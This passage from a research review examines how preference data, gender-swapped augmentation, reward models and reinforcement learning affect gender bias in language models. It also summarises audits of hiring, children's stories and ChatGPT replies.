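Swapping genders can remove a link between gender and style from preference data. Suppose raters chose the warmer of two answers for 70 of 100 requests from women and 30 of 100 requests from men. With a swapped copy of every item added, the warmer answer wins 100 times out of 200 for each gender, so the data no longer train a reward model to associate warmth with women. But if a chosen answer contains a stereotype, its swapped copy trains the model to reward the same stereotype about the other gender.

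Augmentation can also change features of the answers other than gender. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses it to correct reward models that score answers too highly for features such as length, jargon and vagueness. The method rewrites a rejected answer to add more of the unwanted feature, then trains the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer. This reduced the excess preference for all five features tested. The same technique could target stereotypes, but the experiment did not cover gender.

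### How one preference dataset works

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *GenderAlign*, built a preference dataset specifically about gender. They had checked HH-RLHF, a widely used public collection, and found that 293 of the 3,154 chosen answers meant to reduce gender bias were themselves biased. Their own dataset of about 8,000 pairs came together in four steps:

1. They gathered 3,843 sexist statements from two existing datasets and 404 passages from five books about gender.
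2. GPT-3.5 turned each text into a short dialogue, writing both a person's question and an unbiased reply. This reply became the chosen answer.
3. A version of Llama 2 that had learned to follow instructions, but not from human preferences, answered the same question. Its reply became the rejected answer.
4. They used the pairs to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters by DPO.

In one pair, someone asks whether it isn't normal for women to cook at home, and the rejected answer agrees and calls it a traditional role. The dataset contains no gender-swapped copies, so it is more like the new dialogues that Dinan and colleagues collected than like CDA.

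Three people checked the answers and found that 99.7% of the chosen ones were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected ones were biased. So in about half the pairs, neither answer is biased and the chosen one is just better. Zhang and colleagues reply, correctly, that preference training needs only a clear difference between the two answers. But this means the model is partly learning to write like GPT-3.5, and judges may mistake better writing for fairness.

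The next table compares three versions of each model. In the ranking, people ordered the three versions' replies from least to most biased, with 3 points for first place and 1 for last. BBQ is the multiple-choice test from the spillover experiment, and its bias score is 0 when the model's answers don't lean towards stereotypes. The last column gives the correlation between how strongly a model predicts a female pronoun for an occupation and how many women work in it.

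| Model and preference data | Human ranking | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias, unambiguous questions | Occupation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 1.58 | 27.9% | 3.0 | 0.187 |
| 7B, HH-RLHF | 1.91 | 33.1% | 1.9 | −0.123 |
| 7B, GenderAlign | 2.51 | 30.7% | 0.4 | 0.104 |
| 13B, none | 1.64 | 39.0% | 4.1 | 0.267 |
| 13B, HH-RLHF | 2.01 | 40.4% | 5.5 | 0.320 |
| 13B, GenderAlign | 2.35 | 39.2% | 2.8 | 0.195 |

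Human raters clearly favoured GenderAlign, though the 836 test questions come from the same collection as the training data. GenderAlign also ranked better in a comparison using 1,000 pairs from each dataset, matched for the type of gender bias, so its advantage does not come only from containing more material about gender.

The BBQ results are much weaker evidence. Each question has three options, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and none of the smaller models did better than that. If a model can't parse the questions, its answers can hardly show a consistent bias. The larger model did somewhat better than chance, and GenderAlign reduced its bias score by about a third.

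The measured side effect of training on GenderAlign was a small loss of accuracy compared with HH-RLHF, of 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.2 in the larger. (Zhang and colleagues write that the larger GenderAlign model was more accurate than both alternatives, but their own table contradicts this.) Only HH-RLHF reversed the usual stereotype, giving the smaller model a slight tendency to expect women in jobs that men mostly do, but it strengthened the stereotype in the larger model. Because the reversal did not appear in the larger version of the same model, it may well be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their dataset made the models treat men worse or affected groups defined by race or religion.

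### Matched stories and balanced questions

*Mitigating Gender Bias via Fostering Exploratory Thinking in LLMs* (Wei, Abdullah and Huang, 2025) uses preference data that is closer to swapping. A model writes two stories with the same morally ambiguous plot, one with a male protagonist and one with a female, and then judges how each protagonist behaved. If it excuses one and condemns the other, the researchers guide it to a balanced judgement that fits both. They then use the stories and judgements for ordinary fine-tuning or DPO. They report significantly less gender bias, with general ability unchanged or better.

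This approach makes the model's judgements consistent, but not necessarily good. The model could become equally harsh on both protagonists, much as some older chatbots became equally rude about men and women. Whether a balanced judgement is also sensible depends on how the model produces it.

Models can also score higher after training on balanced data because they format their answers better. In the experiment by Paraschou and colleagues, Mistral's accuracy on ambiguous gender questions rose by 10.8 points, while the share of its answers in the required single-letter format rose by 10.5 points. Answers in the wrong format counted as incorrect, so better formatting may account for most of the apparent gain in fairness. Formatting cannot explain Llama's gain of nearly 20 points, because Llama had used the right format from the start.

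### Balanced requests with a biased judge

The most relevant new training study is *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, from Meta. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) created about 2,500 pairs of requests that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (black or white). They marked whether the difference in each pair should affect the answer, and trained only on pairs where it should not.

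In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on 10,000 examples that never mentioned a person. The fine-tuned model treated demographic groups alike but was unhelpful. They then trained it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a request, scores them with a reward model, and favours those that score above the average for that request. The model trained on both requests in every pair, so the training requests were perfectly balanced.

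The gap between groups grew anyway. This model ended with the largest gap of the five versions tested on yes/no decisions about people, and judges rated its open-ended answers the least consistent. Its failures included stereotypes, changes of tone, different advice, and unprompted remarks on the person's gender or race.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the reward model gives a warm answer 6 points and a direct answer 4 when the request concerns a woman. When it concerns a man, the warm answer gets 5 and the direct answer gets 7. GRPO compares only answers to the same request, so it trains the model to give warm answers to requests about women and direct answers to requests about men. Training on equal numbers of both requests does not correct this, because the bias is in the scores.

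Demir and colleagues found a bias in their reward model, which scored identical answers higher when the request mentioned a man or a white person. A uniform bonus would be harmless because it cancels out when answers to the same request are compared. Harm arises when the reward model also ranks answers differently depending on the group mentioned.

The best of the four remedies tested takes the answers written for the male request, swaps their gendered words, and scores them under the female request alongside the answers written for that request. It does the same in reverse for the answers to the female request, and penalises any difference between the average scores of the two sets. Here swapping helps to compare the model's answers, whereas CDA uses it to create training text. This remedy got the highest marks for open-ended answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

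Two of the other remedies also had side effects. Penalising differences in the next word made the model do well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers it inserted short phrases about the person's group. Averaging the reward over both versions of a request reduced stereotypes but led to paragraphs of irrelevant commentary on demographics, possibly because the reward model scored such commentary highly under either version. All four remedies slowed the growth of the gap, but none prevented it.

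This is good evidence that balanced requests are not enough when the reward model is biased. It doesn't show that balancing widened the gap, because all five versions trained on paired requests. The gap might have grown as much or more with unpaired ones.

### Recent audits of hiring and stories

Audits can test a finished product without access to its training data, and several audits of hiring have found the opposite of the traditional bias. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged identical résumés under male and female names. They rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, but they recommended lower pay for women, in some models around 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man. The same model can therefore favor women in hiring and men in pay, and a single score for "gender bias" could hide both biases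 by averaging them.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews similar results. The JobFair benchmark tested ten models with real, anonymised résumés for jobs in healthcare, finance and construction. Seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against them in all three. Changing the content of the résumés made little difference. In a larger test by David Rozado, covering 22 models and 70 professions, nearly all the models preferred women. But the review also cites a contrary finding, and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o have since been superseded, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

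Chatbots still produce the older stereotypes when asked for stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines 67,200 children's stories by 16 models. Each request specified one of 12 kinds of narrator, such as a parent, and one of 35 countries, and asked for a story for either a son or a daughter. Each model received every request five times. The requests didn't describe the child's interests, yet the models repeatedly associated sons and daughters with different possibilities. The study also cites evidence that standard bias scores don't predict bias in long texts such as bedtime stories, so a model that passes a multiple-choice test may still write stereotyped fiction.

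Some apparent gender effects are only noise. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a test with 919 medical cases in which swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer 14.9% of the time, about as often as a harmless rewording did. An audit that counts changed answers therefore needs a rewording test as a baseline. This problem applies less to the hiring results, since random sensitivity to wording would not make model after model favour women.

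Current assistants also don't clearly favour one gender. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, and found that which gender the models favoured usually depended on how the request signalled gender.

### Earlier audits of ChatGPT

In October 2024, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI published the largest audit of real conversations. They took 1.1 million requests from ChatGPT users and generated new replies as if the user had a typically male or female name. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all of which have since been replaced. They then used GPT-4o to compare the replies and assess whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

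Replies vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If a model suggests nursing to John as often as to Mary, the net score is zero. For gender, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.86).

The net rate was below 0.1% of reply pairs for random requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies, such as their accuracy or clarity. Reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as ordinary ones, so this audit shows no sign of over-correction. However, it covers only names, and ChatGPT knew the user's name in about 15% of chats. Outsiders also can't repeat the study exactly, because the conversations are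 private.

Three months earlier, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) had reached a very different result in *Surprising gender biases in GPT* with another kind of question. They asked three models to imagine who had written each of 40 childish sentences, 20 with stereotypes or explicit mentions of girls and 20 with their male counterparts. GPT-3.5 attributed the male sentences to a female writer 53.5% of the time, but the female sentences to a male writer only 5% of the time. The figures were 31.2% and 4.3% for GPT-4, and 25.0% and 2.7% for GPT-4o.

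They also asked GPT-4 whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The table gives its average answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the last two rows, a bomb disposal expert has to use physical violence against an innocent person.

| Act | Victim is a woman | Victim is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Abuse | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| Torture | 4.25 | 4.74 |
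| Violence by a male expert | 1.75 | 3.85 |
| Violence by a female expert | 3.10 | 6.40 |

The gap for torture was not significant, but the others were large. GPT-4 rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than harassing her, which makes little moral sense. When Fulgu and Capraro asked it directly to rank the acts, it gave the same ranking for male and female victims, with harassment as the least serious.

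Fulgu and Capraro attribute the asymmetry to fine-tuning that focused more on women in male roles and violence against women than on men in female roles and violence against men. They argue that the training text is an unlikely source because people don't show such extreme preferences. When they asked GPT-3.5 why it had given a girl's name to a child who drew himself as a boy, its answers often mentioned "diversity". But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and they never tested a version without fine-tuning.

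A simpler explanation for the results on the sentences, though not the dilemmas, could be that GPT-3.5 tended to attribute sentences to female writers whatever the topic. It would then rarely contradict a female stereotype and often contradict a male one. For example, it attributed "My favourite colour is blue" to a girl every time. The statistical tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, since asking one question 20 or 50 times shows how stable the answer to that question is, not whether similar questions would get similar answers.

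The reversal had appeared in older chat models too. *Learning from Red Teaming* (2023) scored replies to gender-swapped messages with Vader, the sentiment program from the Twitter experiments. Every model tested replied more positively about women, whether or not a method to reduce bias had been applied. The paper suggests this is because the models often objected explicitly to stereotypes about women but not to those about men.

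### What else could explain a reversed gap

Companies rarely disclose whether they trained their assistants on gender-swapped dialogues, on answers that object to sexism, or on neither, and an outside audit could give the same result in each case. At least four factors other than augmentation could also explain that result.

**The original training text.** Gadhia and colleagues found that even before fine-tuning, the base model of OLMo 3 portrayed workers as women more often than United States employment figures would predict in nearly all of 84 occupations. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compares base models with versions fine-tuned on instructions. Fine-tuning generally made the models' answers more expert, but hardly changed which groups got the more expert answers.

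**Fine-tuning in general.** The steady rise in female characters over OLMo 3's fine-tuning stages fits this explanation, but the trend is uncertain. Part of the first jump may be due to the base model receiving a different prompt because it can't follow instructions, and the margins of error for the three later stages overlap heavily. *SPAGBias* (2026) found a similar shift in Llama 3 8B, which associated all public spaces with men before instruction training and some with women afterwards.

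*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five strong reward models trained on partly overlapping preference data. Their gender biases did not all run in the same direction, which suggests that the direction depends more on the individual training run than on the data. The model that showed the least bias on one gender test had the strongest preference for stereotypes on another.

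In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 harmless examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. The share of unacceptable answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The change barely showed up in general safety tests. Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to resemble the training examples, so the effect of ordinary data is probably smaller. Still, even someone who read all of an assistant's training data might not be able to tell why it favours one gender.

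### Comparing models before and after training

Testing the same model before and after a stage of training can rule out some of these explanations, but results so far conflict. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful gender stereotypes in four OpenAI models were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning than before, whereas Demir and colleagues found that reinforcement learning widened the gap between groups.

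The models' starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's models already had stereotypes that training could reduce, while Demir and colleagues began with a model they had deliberately trained on text without people, so its gap could hardly shrink. The reward models and the measures of bias also differed. Reinforcement learning therefore has no fixed effect on gender bias, and auditing a finished assistant can't show whether this stage increased or reduced its bias.

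*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) comes closest to testing augmentation in a commercial model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them men's and half women's, and then replaced half of the data with deliberately biased, model-written text. The model then recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and hired more women and fewer men. The researchers suspect that earlier fairness training had made the model sensitive to gender bias and that the biased text strengthened this reaction, but they could not check because they had no version of GPT-4o mini without that training. The experiment used biased text rather than the swapped copies used in CDA, so it shows that augmentation can have unexpected effects on such a model, but not that CDA would favour women.

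A direct test would compare an assistant trained with gender-swapped copies of its training examples to one trained with exact duplicates. The early CDA experiments on Twitter and Reddit lacked this comparison. Researchers outside the large companies could already run the test on OLMo 3's instruction examples, because its training data is public.
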